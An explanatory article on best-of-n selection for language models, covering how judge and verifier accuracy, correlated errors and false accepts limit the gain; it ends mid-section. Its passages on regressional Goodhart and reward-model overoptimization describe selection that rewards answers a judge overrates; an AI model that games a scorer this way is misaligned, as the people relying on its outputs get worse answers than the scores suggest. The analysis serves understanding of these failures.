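# Best-of-n selection and how the quality of the judge limits it

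## Drawing many candidates and keeping one

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better output from an AI system without retraining it. The system independently generates n candidate answers to the same prompt, a judge scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Language models can produce different answers to the same prompt because they choose each word partly at random. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as other names for the method.

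Drawing n candidates takes n times as much compute as drawing one, plus the compute to judge them. How much this improves the final answer depends heavily on how good the judge is.

### Eight drafts of a letter

Suppose a model writes eight drafts of a letter apologising for a late refund, and a judge scores each out of ten. Suppose also that somebody knows each draft's true quality, meaning how well it does what the sender wants, whatever score the judge gives it. In practice nobody knows this, which is why there is a judge. The numbers here are invented.

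| Draft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 5.1 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| True quality | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

Draft 4 has the highest score, so it is the one sent. Its true quality is 6.6, and the eight drafts average 5.8, so selection gained 0.8 points over sending one at random. A perfect judge would have picked draft 7 and gained 2.0 points. The judge overrated draft 4 by 1.3 points, and without that error would have picked a different draft. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so converting them to marks out of a hundred would not change which draft is sent.

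The same table also gives the result for smaller n. If we keep the higher-scored draft from each of the 28 possible pairs, the average true quality is 6.4. Groups of four give 6.8. All eight give 6.6, slightly less, because the overrated draft 4 is now always in the group and always wins. These eight drafts are made up, so they aren't evidence about real judges, but OpenAI recommends this kind of averaging for measuring best-of-n. If the judge ranks M samples from worst to best, the sample at rank i wins in a fraction C(i−1, n−1) / C(M, n) of the groups of size n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each sample's true quality by that fraction and adding the results gives an estimate for any n up to M from a single batch of samples.

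### Judges and tasks

Anything that can rank candidates can serve as the judge. Human raters are the obvious choice, but they are slow and expensive. A reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to score answers, can replace them. A verifier checks whether an answer is correct. It may be a set of unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and check the result), a proof checker, or a language model prompted to judge correctness. Majority voting, which returns the most frequent final answer among the samples, is a borderline case. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, counts it as a verifier, while Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, treat it as an alternative to selection by a verifier.

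For some tasks, such as writing a letter or a summary, true quality lies on a continuous scale, so the natural measure of success is how far the average rises. Researchers also use the win rate, which is how often the kept answer beats a single fresh draw. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the win rate by the judge's own score is at most n/(n+1). The fresh draw and the n candidates all have the same chance of being the best, so the fresh draw has at least a 1 in n + 1 chance. With eight candidates, the kept answer can therefore win at most 89% of the time. The same cap applies to the win rate on true quality, but a judge who makes mistakes falls short of it.

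An arithmetic answer, by contrast, is right or wrong. Zhang and Li measure the gain on such tasks as the accuracy of the kept answer minus the accuracy of a single answer. The gain varies a good deal between models, and part of the reason must be how much each model's samples differ, since even a perfect judge adds nothing when all eight samples give the same answer.

### Coverage, and picking the right one

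For right-or-wrong tasks, Iyengar splits success into two factors:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the judge picks a correct one, given that one exists)

The probability that at least one of n candidates is correct goes by the name of coverage, or pass@n. If a single sample is correct with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, all n are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, and so

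coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model solves a problem on 20% of its tries, eight tries give coverage of 1 − 0.8^8, about 83%. A perfect judge would therefore raise success from 20% to 83%, roughly a fourfold improvement. With a judge that picks at random, success stays at 20%, because the judge picks a correct candidate only 24% of the time when one exists, and 83% of 24% is 20%. The benefit of drawing eight candidates on this problem therefore depends entirely on raising that 24% towards 100%. A proof checker gets close to 100%, but a language model reading over a solution may not.

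The formula for coverage applies to one problem at a time, and using it with an average solve rate gives estimates that are far too high. Iyengar shows this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The model's average solve rate is 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would cover 96% of them. Calculated from each problem's own solve rate, coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems, even in ten tries. With many more tries, coverage rises to 98%, while the accuracy of a majority vote over the samples stays near 43%.

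A better way of choosing among the candidates could raise the result from 43% to at most 98%, but drawing more candidates does not close that gap by itself.

### Noise and bias

Judges go wrong in two ways, and the difference matters for what anyone can do about it.

Noise is error that is independent from one rating to the next, as when a rater gives the same letter a 6 before lunch and a 7 after it. The average of four independent ratings has half the typical error of one rating, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. Bias is error that recurs whenever the same candidate is rated. A rater who always overrates long letters will overrate the same long letter each time, so averaging those ratings doesn't reduce the bias. Other raters may well share the bias, in which case adding them doesn't help either.

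Iyengar represents both noise and bias in a single model. Each candidate has its own probability q that a judge will accept it on any given call, and the calls are independent once q is fixed. If a wrong answer has q = 0.3, one call accepts it 30% of the time, but a majority of nine calls accepts it only about 10% of the time. This error is noise, and its rate approaches zero as calls are added. If a more plausible wrong answer has q = 0.8, a majority of nine accepts it 98% of the time. Repetition makes this error worse because the majority converges on the judge's more likely verdict, whether or not it is correct.

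On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the same collection, Iyengar finds that a third of the wrong answers are plausible enough to fool at least six out of eight language-model judges. If one judge accepts such an answer, a second will usually make the same mistake.

### How hard n candidates push: KL divergence

Adding 8 candidates makes more difference when n is 8 than when n is 1,000, so n alone is a poor measure of how strongly the judge's preferences affect the output. Researchers instead use KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's original one. It is calculated by dividing each selected answer's probability under best-of-n by its probability under the plain model, taking the natural logarithm, and averaging over the selected answers. The result is in nats and is zero when selection leaves the distribution unchanged.

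OpenAI offers a simple case to build intuition. Keep drawing until a sample lands in some chosen set, and the divergence is minus the logarithm of the chance that one draw lands there. If the set is the top 1/n of answers, that makes ln n. Best-of-n does something similar but looser, since the best of eight draws misses the top eighth about one time in three. The usual formula is accordingly a little smaller:

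KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be an answer's percentile in the judge's ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The percentile of a single draw is uniformly distributed. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability u^n, so its density at u is n·u^(n−1). Because a single draw has density 1, this is also the ratio of the new distribution to the old one. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is the average of the ratio's logarithm over best-of-n draws, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

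| n | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Each further nat requires nearly three times as many candidates, which OpenAI calls the main limitation of the method. In its settings as of 2022, such as summarization, reinforcement learning (training the model itself to score well) could typically go to about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach that distance. At small distances, though, best-of-n improves more per nat than reinforcement learning does.

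The formula does not include the judge's accuracy. At n = 64, an excellent judge and a terrible one move the output equally far, though towards different answers, as long as each scores consistently and without ties.

For years papers quoted the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that in general it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the judge prefers 1, so best-of-n returns 1 with probability 1 − 1/2^n. The output distribution can move at most to "always 1", which is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, from where it started. Yet the formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n. It is too high because the draws repeat answers, and once one of them is 1, further draws can't change the output.

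The formula works well when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single answer has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 64 candidates and a δ of one in a million, that is less than a hundredth of a nat. The formula is therefore safe to use for essays and long solutions, whose exact wording almost never recurs, but not for one-word answers.

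### Where the method came from and who uses it

Reranking a list of outputs with a second model is an old idea, but its present form owes most to OpenAI. In 2020, OpenAI sampled many summaries of each Reddit post and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. In 2021, it did the same with WebGPT's answers, which came from a model that searched the web. Zhang and Li credit Cobbe and colleagues with bringing verifier-based selection to grade-school mathematics, also in 2021.

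By 2026, drawing several answers and choosing among them had become common on reasoning tasks. The most expensive settings of commercial models use similar methods. OpenAI described the pro version of GPT-5, its 2025 flagship, as the ordinary thinking model with parallel computation added when it answers, but it does not reveal how this works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system picks one attempt or merges several. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reported that Deep Think, Google's high-compute mode, scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high thinking setting. The two differ in model version as well as in mode, so the gap does not measure what selection contributes.

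Coding tools are more open about using best-of-n. OpenAI's *Command line options*, the manual for its coding agent Codex, lists a setting for one to four attempts at a cloud task and labels it "best-of-N". In its announcement of the feature, OpenAI invited users to compare the attempts and pick the best approach, so the judge is a person. Cursor, another coding tool, added a command in spring 2026 that gives one task to several models, each working in its own copy of the code. Another agent comments on the results, and the user picks one or asks the agent to merge the good parts. This stretches the definition of best-of-n, since the candidates don't come from a single distribution.

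Automated selection in coding often has more than one stage. CodeMonkeys, a 2025 bug-fixing system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, had a model write ten candidate edits for each reported bug, along with tests. A separate selection step then chose the final edit from the three that passed the most tests.

Developers can also use selection before releasing a model. Meta used best-of-n on Llama 2 in 2023 to produce answers for further training, and Beirami and colleagues cite several later projects that train a model to imitate its own best-of-n output directly. The n candidates are then generated during training, and the model only has to generate one answer when someone uses it. Answers selected because the judge overrated them also go into the training data.

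## How noise in the judge's scores shrinks the gain

When true quality lies on a continuous scale, a short formula gives the average gain from best-of-n with an imperfect judge. It uses only the number of candidates, how much they differ in quality, and how closely the judge's scores follow that quality. Real judges break some of its assumptions, but it is the natural starting point because it shows the effect of random error alone.

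### The gain formula

Let σ be the standard deviation of true quality among a model's candidates for one prompt, and let ρ, the judge correlation, be the correlation between their scores and their true quality. If ρ is 1, the scores put the candidates in the right order, and if ρ is 0, they carry no information about quality. The judge of the eight letters has a ρ of 0.85.

Suppose that score and quality are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and a plot of one against the other is an oval cloud with no bends in it. Rescale the scores so that they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and call the rescaled score z. Each candidate's quality is then

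quality = average + ρσz + r

The remainder r is the part of quality that the score misses. It averages zero at every level of z, so picking the highest z neither raises nor lowers it on average, and the whole gain comes from the term ρσz. The winner's z is the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. If e(n) is the average value of that largest draw, then

expected gain = ρ × σ × e(n)

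By the same reasoning as for percentiles in the KL formula, the largest of n draws lies below x with probability Φ(x)^n, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw does. Averaging x over the resulting distribution gives these values, in units of σ:

| n | Gain with a perfect judge, e(n) | Gain with ρ = 0.6 | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 3.72 |
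| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 4.29 |

If σ is one point out of ten, the letter a perfect judge picks from ten drafts is, on average, 1.54 points better than a single draft. With a judge whose ρ is 0.6, the average gain is 0.92 points. Returns diminish quickly for both judges. With the perfect judge, raising n from 10 to 100 adds 0.97 points, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds another 0.73.

The last column, √(2 ln n), is the usual approximation to e(n) for large n, and e(n) can never exceed it. For any positive λ, exp(λ·e(n)) is at most the average of exp(λ × the largest draw), because the exponential function curves upwards. That average is at most n·exp(λ²/2), because the exponential for the largest draw is no larger than the sum of the exponentials for all n draws, which averages n·exp(λ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives e(n) ≤ (ln n)/λ + λ/2, and setting λ = √(2 ln n) makes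 the right-hand side √(2 ln n). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds the classical result that the gap between e(n) and √(2 ln n) shrinks to zero as n grows. It shrinks slowly, and the approximation is 40% too high at n = 10 and still 15% too high at n = 1,000.

Best-of-n with a perfect judge gains nearly as much as any method could for the same KL divergence. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that when quality is normally distributed, moving the output by KL nats can gain at most σ√(2·KL), and that the amount of preference data used to build the judge sets a further cap. Best of 1,000 moves the output by 5.9 nats, so the first cap is 3.44σ. A perfect judge gains 3.24σ, while a judge with a ρ of 0.6 moves the output just as far but gains only 1.94σ.

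The mathematics comes from the theory of order statistics, which deals with samples sorted by size. When items are sorted by one measurement, statisticians call a second measurement of each item its concomitant. Here, items are sorted by score, and true quality is the concomitant. David, O'Connell and Yang (1977), in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, worked out the average rank on one measurement of the item ranked r-th on a correlated one. They found that the large-sample results need only small corrections even when n is modest.

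### What a weaker judge costs in candidates

Because ρ multiplies everything else, a judge with a ρ of 0.6 gets 60% of the perfect judge's gain at every n. Making up the difference takes many more candidates. Matching the perfect judge's gain from 10 candidates requires an e(n) of 1.54/0.6, or 2.56, which takes about 120 candidates. Matching its gain from 100 candidates takes about 40,000.

A rule of thumb follows from the large-n approximation. Suppose the weaker judge needs m candidates to match a perfect judge's n. Setting ρ√(2 ln m) equal to √(2 ln n) gives ln m = (ln n)/ρ², so

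m ≈ n^(1/ρ²)

For a ρ of 0.6, the rule's exponent is 2.8. The rule gets the general behaviour right, in that the number of candidates needed grows as a power of n and the exponent rises steeply as ρ falls. But at small n it greatly overstates that number, giving 600 candidates instead of 120 at n = 10. The correct exponent is 2.1 at n = 10 and only 2.3 at n = 100, so the formula with e(n) is safer at any practical n.

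Improving the judge a little is often more worthwhile than adding candidates. With 100 candidates, raising ρ from 0.6 to 0.7 helps as much as increasing the number of candidates to about 350.

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, derive the same formula, with a constant times √(ln n) in place of e(n), and compare it with data. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, write up to 30 candidate headlines, paper titles, abstracts, reviews and posts in the style of particular users, and had reward models choose among them. They measured true quality by the overlap in wording with what the user had written, which is crude but gave them a value for every candidate and so a value of ρ. After they allowed for users and prompts on which a reward model failed, the predicted curves came within 3% of the measured ones, although their appendix gives an error of about 9% for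 one reward model on headlines. They also let the constant absorb small departures from normality, so the match supports the shape of the curve more than its exact height.

### From accuracy on pairs to ρ

Researchers who test judges usually report accuracy instead of ρ. Accuracy is how often the judge gives the better of two answers the higher score. Under joint normality, either measure determines the other exactly.

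Take two random candidates for the same prompt. The difference in their quality and the difference in their scores are also jointly normal, with averages of zero and the same correlation ρ. The judge is right when the two differences have the same sign. After rescaling, we can write the quality difference as a and the score difference as ρa + √(1 − ρ²)·b, where a and b are independent standard normal draws. Now plot the point (a, b). It is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. One straight line through the origin separates positive from negative quality differences, another does the same for score differences, and the lines meet at an angle of arccos ρ. The signs disagree only in the two wedges between the lines, which take up a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of all directions. Accuracy is therefore 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which rearranges to

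ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − ½))

| Accuracy on random pairs | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1 |

A judge with a ρ of 0.6 therefore gets about 70% of pairs right. Improving accuracy helps most when accuracy is low. Going from 60% to 70% nearly doubles the gain from best-of-n, while going from 90% to 100% increases it by only about 5%.

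The formula assumes that both answers in a pair are random draws from the same model on the same prompt, which is often not true of test sets. If the pairs were chosen so that one answer is plainly better, accuracy will be higher than on random pairs and the formula will give too large a ρ. Noisy labels make the estimate of ρ too small. Suppose a judge and a human rater each pick the truly better answer 70% of the time and make independent errors. Their scores then correlate at about 0.35, and they agree on only 61% of pairs. Anyone who treats the rater's choices as the truth will therefore measure the judge's accuracy as 61% instead of 70%.

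Scores on a test set can still be a good guide to which reward model to use. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 113 reward models for best-of-n on seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. The reward models' average results on those benchmarks had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2. The correlation was weaker for instruction following and for one set of factual questions.

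### Averaging several ratings

The formula also shows how much it is worth to average away a judge's noise. Suppose that each score is the true quality plus an independent error with variance τ². Then

ρ² = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

and a ρ of 0.6 means that the errors have a standard deviation a third larger than that of quality itself. Averaging k independent ratings divides τ² by k, which gives

ρ for k ratings = √( kρ² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ²) )

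Five independent raters, each with a ρ of 0.6, have a combined ρ of 0.86. With ten candidates, using all five raters instead of one raises the gain from 0.92σ to 1.32σ, about as much as a single rater would get from 45 candidates.

When ratings are the main expense, the formula helps to decide whether to rate more candidates or to collect more ratings of each one. Suppose we can afford 100 ratings from raters like these. Rating 100 candidates once each gives a gain of 1.50σ. Rating 50 candidates twice each gives 1.64σ, and we only have to generate half as many. Rating 10 candidates ten times each gives only 1.42σ, because the more accurate scores don't make up for having so few letters to choose from.

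All this assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If half of the error variance is a bias that every rater shares, such as a preference for long letters, five raters reach a ρ of 0.70 instead of 0.86, and an unlimited number would reach only 0.73.

The standard way to express this is as an effective number of independent raters. If the errors of any two raters have correlation φ, then k raters are worth

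k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. As k grows, this approaches 1/φ and never passes it.

For language models, φ is large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge, for 1,000 items, whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. This made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models gave verdicts that were either right or wrong, not scores, but if errors in scores were equally correlated, nine judges with a ρ of 0.6 each would together reach 0.74 instead of the 0.91 expected with independent errors.

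*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent ones on one set of answer pairs, and 3.4 and 2.9 on two others. Asking the same model again helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), votes from copies of one Qwen3 model correlated at between 0.94 and 0.97. By the formula above, nine votes that correlate at 0.95 are worth 1.05 independent votes. Votes from copies of a MiniMax model were less correlated, at about 0.7, but nine of them are still worth only 1.4 independent votes.

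A panel can do worse than its best member. On one of Kohli's three sets of items, the best single model was right 84% of the time and the panel of nine 78%, because the majority often shared a mistake and outvoted the best model. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of what the panel had lost through correlated errors. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, prove that combining imperfect scores to predict true quality, however they are weighted, cannot reduce the error below the variation in quality that none of the scores captures. They use combined scores to steer a generator instead of picking from a list, but the result concerns prediction, so it also applies to a panel of judges. If no judge detects that a letter gets the customer's name wrong, averaging their scores will not correct for it.

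### Why the winner's score is too high

Draft 4 won among the eight letters with a score of 7.9, but its true quality was 6.6. We should expect the winner's score to be higher than its true quality, even if the judge is right on average about every candidate.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three projects have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average. With four projects the excess is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. These are the values of e(n), because the projects are equally good and their estimates differ only by error.

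Real differences between the candidates reduce the excess, though less than the original paper suggested. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time. The paper reported an average disappointment of 0.22 in this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it to 0.54 after a reader pointed out a mistake in the simulation.

The curse does not depend on the normal distribution. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves this by comparing the candidate that wins with the one that is truly best. The winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's, and its true quality is at most as high. The winner's score therefore exceeds its quality by at least as much as the best candidate's score exceeds its own. If the judge is right on average about each candidate, the best candidate's excess averages zero, so the winner's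 averages zero or more.

Under joint normality, we can say exactly how much of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, write the score as true quality X plus an independent error Z, and show that

E[X | score] = E[X] + (score − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The expression on the left is the average quality of candidates with a given score. The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality, which is ρ², or 0.36 when ρ is 0.6. Suppose that drafts average 5.8 with a σ of one point, and that the judge doesn't score too high or too low on average. The best of ten drafts will typically score about 8.4, which is 2.6 above average. We should expect only 36% of that lead to come from quality, so the expected quality of the chosen letter is 6.7.

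Breeders have used the same relationship since at least the 1930s. When a farmer breeds the heaviest animals, their offspring are heavier than average, but by less than the parents were, because part of the parents' weight came from feed and luck. In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is the parents' lead over the average, R is the offspring's lead, and h² is heritability, the share of the variation that offspring can inherit. For best-of-n, the winner's lead in score replaces S and ρ² replaces h². Since the scores have a standard deviation of σ/ρ, S equals (σ/ρ) × e(n), and multiplying by ρ² gives back ρ × σ × e(n).

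Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, test this relationship on language models. In their experiments, Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, producing four versions at a time, and the version that scored best on a small set of questions won. Those questions serve as the judge, and the noise comes from which questions are included. Hu and Tang measured how much of the winner's lead held up on other questions. With 16 questions, the share ranged from 1% to 51% across their settings. The ratio calculated from the normal model was off by 0.06 on average over nine settings and various numbers of questions. It tended to be too high where a few rewrites were disastrously bad, because the normal model doesn't account for such outliers. When they estimated the ratio during a run and shrank the winners' leads by it, the average lead came within 0.6 percentage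 points of the real one. Without the shrinkage, it was 5 points too high.

An error that affects every candidate in a batch equally doesn't change which one wins. If a rater in a generous mood adds a point to every draft, the winning score is a point too high, but the same draft stays on top. Hu and Tang separate this kind of error from the error particular to each candidate, and use only the latter to calculate the winner's lead. A bias that several raters share is different, because it favours some candidates over others and so lowers ρ.

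AI safety researchers call the gap between the winner's score and its quality regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways this can happen. The regressional variant is the simplest, because selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. They call it unavoidable, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, by using Bayes' rule to work out what a score implies about quality.

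It can be both, because the two works address different losses. Bayes' rule corrects the forecast for the letter from 8.4 to 6.7. It does not recover the gain lost to noise, because shrinking every score by the same fraction leaves the ranking, and so the choice, unchanged. It can change the choice only if the judge's scores are noisier for some candidates than for others.

### Noise slows the gain but never reverses it

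With independent noise, ρ equals σ/√(σ² + τ²), which shrinks as the noise grows but never reaches zero. Since e(n) rises with every added candidate, the expected gain does too. Even with a judge whose ρ is 0.1, who ranks only 53% of pairs correctly, choosing from 1,000 candidates gives an expected gain of 0.32σ. An extra candidate can still make the result worse in a single batch, as it did when the overrated draft 4 joined the other letters.

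Gao and colleagues point out this implication because their results contradict it. As they selected harder on a reward model's score, true quality first rose and then fell, so their reward models must have been making a different kind of error.

The formula assumes that the judge is equally good over the whole range of scores, which fails in practice. Zhang and He note that ρ is often lower among the best candidates, where training examples are scarce and the differences are subtle. Best-of-n picks from that range, so a ρ measured over all candidates will overestimate the gain. The formula also assumes that errors have the thin tails of a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether hard selection is useless or harmful depends on those tails.

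The value of ρ can also vary greatly between prompts. Zhang and He used one reward model for all users to choose titles for scholarly papers, and its scores correlated negatively with quality on 46% of the prompts. On those prompts it tended to pick worse titles than random selection would. This cancelled its gains on the other prompts, so overall it did no better than random selection.

Finally, a normal distribution has no upper limit, so drawing more letters can always turn up a slightly better one. An arithmetic answer is either right or wrong, so once the candidates include a correct one, drawing more can't improve on it.

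## The accuracy limit when a verifier accepts some wrong answers

On right-or-wrong tasks, a verifier that accepts even a small share of wrong answers puts an upper limit on accuracy, however many candidates we draw. The limit is lowest on hard problems, where people most want to draw many candidates.

### How coverage grows with n

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurements of coverage. One test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. An edit to the code counts as correct if the project's unit tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per issue, it solved 56% at least once, while the best system then available solved 43% with a single attempt. Sampling a cheap model repeatedly could also save money.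 Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

On a single problem, the failure rate (1 − p)^n shrinks exponentially. Over a benchmark it falls much more slowly, because some problems have a p close to zero. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), replacing (1 − p)^n with exp(−np) and averaging over problems gives a failure rate proportional to n^(−α). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalysed the SWE-bench Lite attempts and estimated α at 0.12, compared with 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Halving the share of unsolved problems takes about eight times as many attempts when α is 0.34, and about 320 times as many when it is 0.12.

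On SWE-bench Lite, the same tests are used to pick the edit and grade it, so coverage equals the success rate. Math problems have no such tests. On the MATH problems where a majority vote stays near 43%, Brown and colleagues measured coverage of 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. They tried a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of the three was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Rare correct answers don't help a vote because they don't change which answer is most common.

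Even unit tests sometimes accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave different results on the same edit. In CodeContests, a dataset of competitive programming problems, they found that the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct.

### The success formula

Two rates describe a verifier that either accepts or rejects each answer. The true-accept rate τ is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the false-accept rate f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a single candidate is correct with probability p, then

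a = τp is the chance that it is correct and accepted, and

s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted at all.

Now draw n candidates and pick one at random from those that the verifier accepts. If it accepts none, count that as a failure. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^n. Each accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, and picking at random among them leaves that probability unchanged. The chance of success is therefore

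S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Iyengar proves this formula and a longer version for candidates from several models. As n grows, the second factor approaches 1, so S approaches a/s, the precision limit.

Take a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, which sounds respectable.

| n | Coverage, p = 0.1 | Success, p = 0.1 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Success, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
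| 1 | 10% | 9% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 67% | 63% | 15% |
| 1,000 | >99.9% | 67% | >99.9% | 15% |

On the harder problem, a thousand candidates almost always include a correct one, but the system still returns a wrong answer 85% of the time. The verifier accepts about five wrong answers for every correct one because there are so many more wrong candidates. For the same reason, most positive results from a fairly accurate medical test are false alarms when the disease is rare.

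The limit is easiest to calculate in odds. Before verification, the odds that an answer is correct are p to 1 − p. Acceptance multiplies them by τ/f, which is 18 here. At p = 0.01, odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, so the limit is about 15%. A limit of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so τ/f would have to be about 1,900. With τ still at 0.9, f would have to fall to about 0.05%, a hundredth of this verifier's 5%.

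If f is zero, a verifier that rejects some correct answers still has a limit of 100%, as long as τ is above zero. A low τ only means drawing more candidates. With a single candidate, though, rejecting a correct answer loses it, because there is no other candidate to fall back on. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a larger set of coding issues, in which a language model judged the edits. With one attempt per issue, discarding edits that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

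False accepts matter little when n is small. Iyengar proves that they lower success by at most n × f, compared with a verifier that has the same τ and never accepts a wrong answer. If f is 0.05%, the loss is at most 5 percentage points with 100 candidates. The bound becomes useless at n = 20 if f is 5%, because it then allows a loss of 100 percentage points.

The precision limit applies to one problem at a time, as the coverage formula does. Suppose p is 0.5 on half the problems and 0.01 on the other half. The limits are 95% and 15%, so accuracy over the whole set can reach at most 55%. Putting the average p into the formula would overstate this limit as 86%.

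### Why weak models cannot sample their way to the top

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested how much the limit matters for code. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python exercises with a few tests each, and their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether a program was correct. They sampled at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Because the extended tests include the original ones, the verifier never rejects a correct program, so all its errors are false accepts.

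The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For several models, the precision limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not match GPT-4o however many programs they wrote.

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas f is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Iyengar measured f on HumanEval+ for 17 models and found that it rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs are probably nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs. When Stroebl and colleagues read ten wrong programs that had passed, they found faults such as mishandling an empty list, turning decimals into whole numbers, and running too slowly on large inputs.

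Weak models still have a lower accuracy limit because their p is so low. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time with an f of 31%, and a weak model is right 5% of the time with an f of 1.5%. If all exercises were equally hard and τ were 1, the limit would be 97% for the strong model and 78% for the weak one. The weak model would therefore never match the strong model's first-attempt accuracy of 90%.

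An f measured on one model's answers therefore doesn't carry over to another's. Adjusting the threshold can correct for this with reward models, but unit tests have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama models on mathematics problems. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of 19 reward models. After he reset each threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would produce.

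### When wrong answers carry a cost

Code with a hidden bug can do more harm than no code, but the analysis so far has treated a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. To account for this harm, Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to each correct program, −c to each wrong program that passed the tests, and 0 to finding no passing program.

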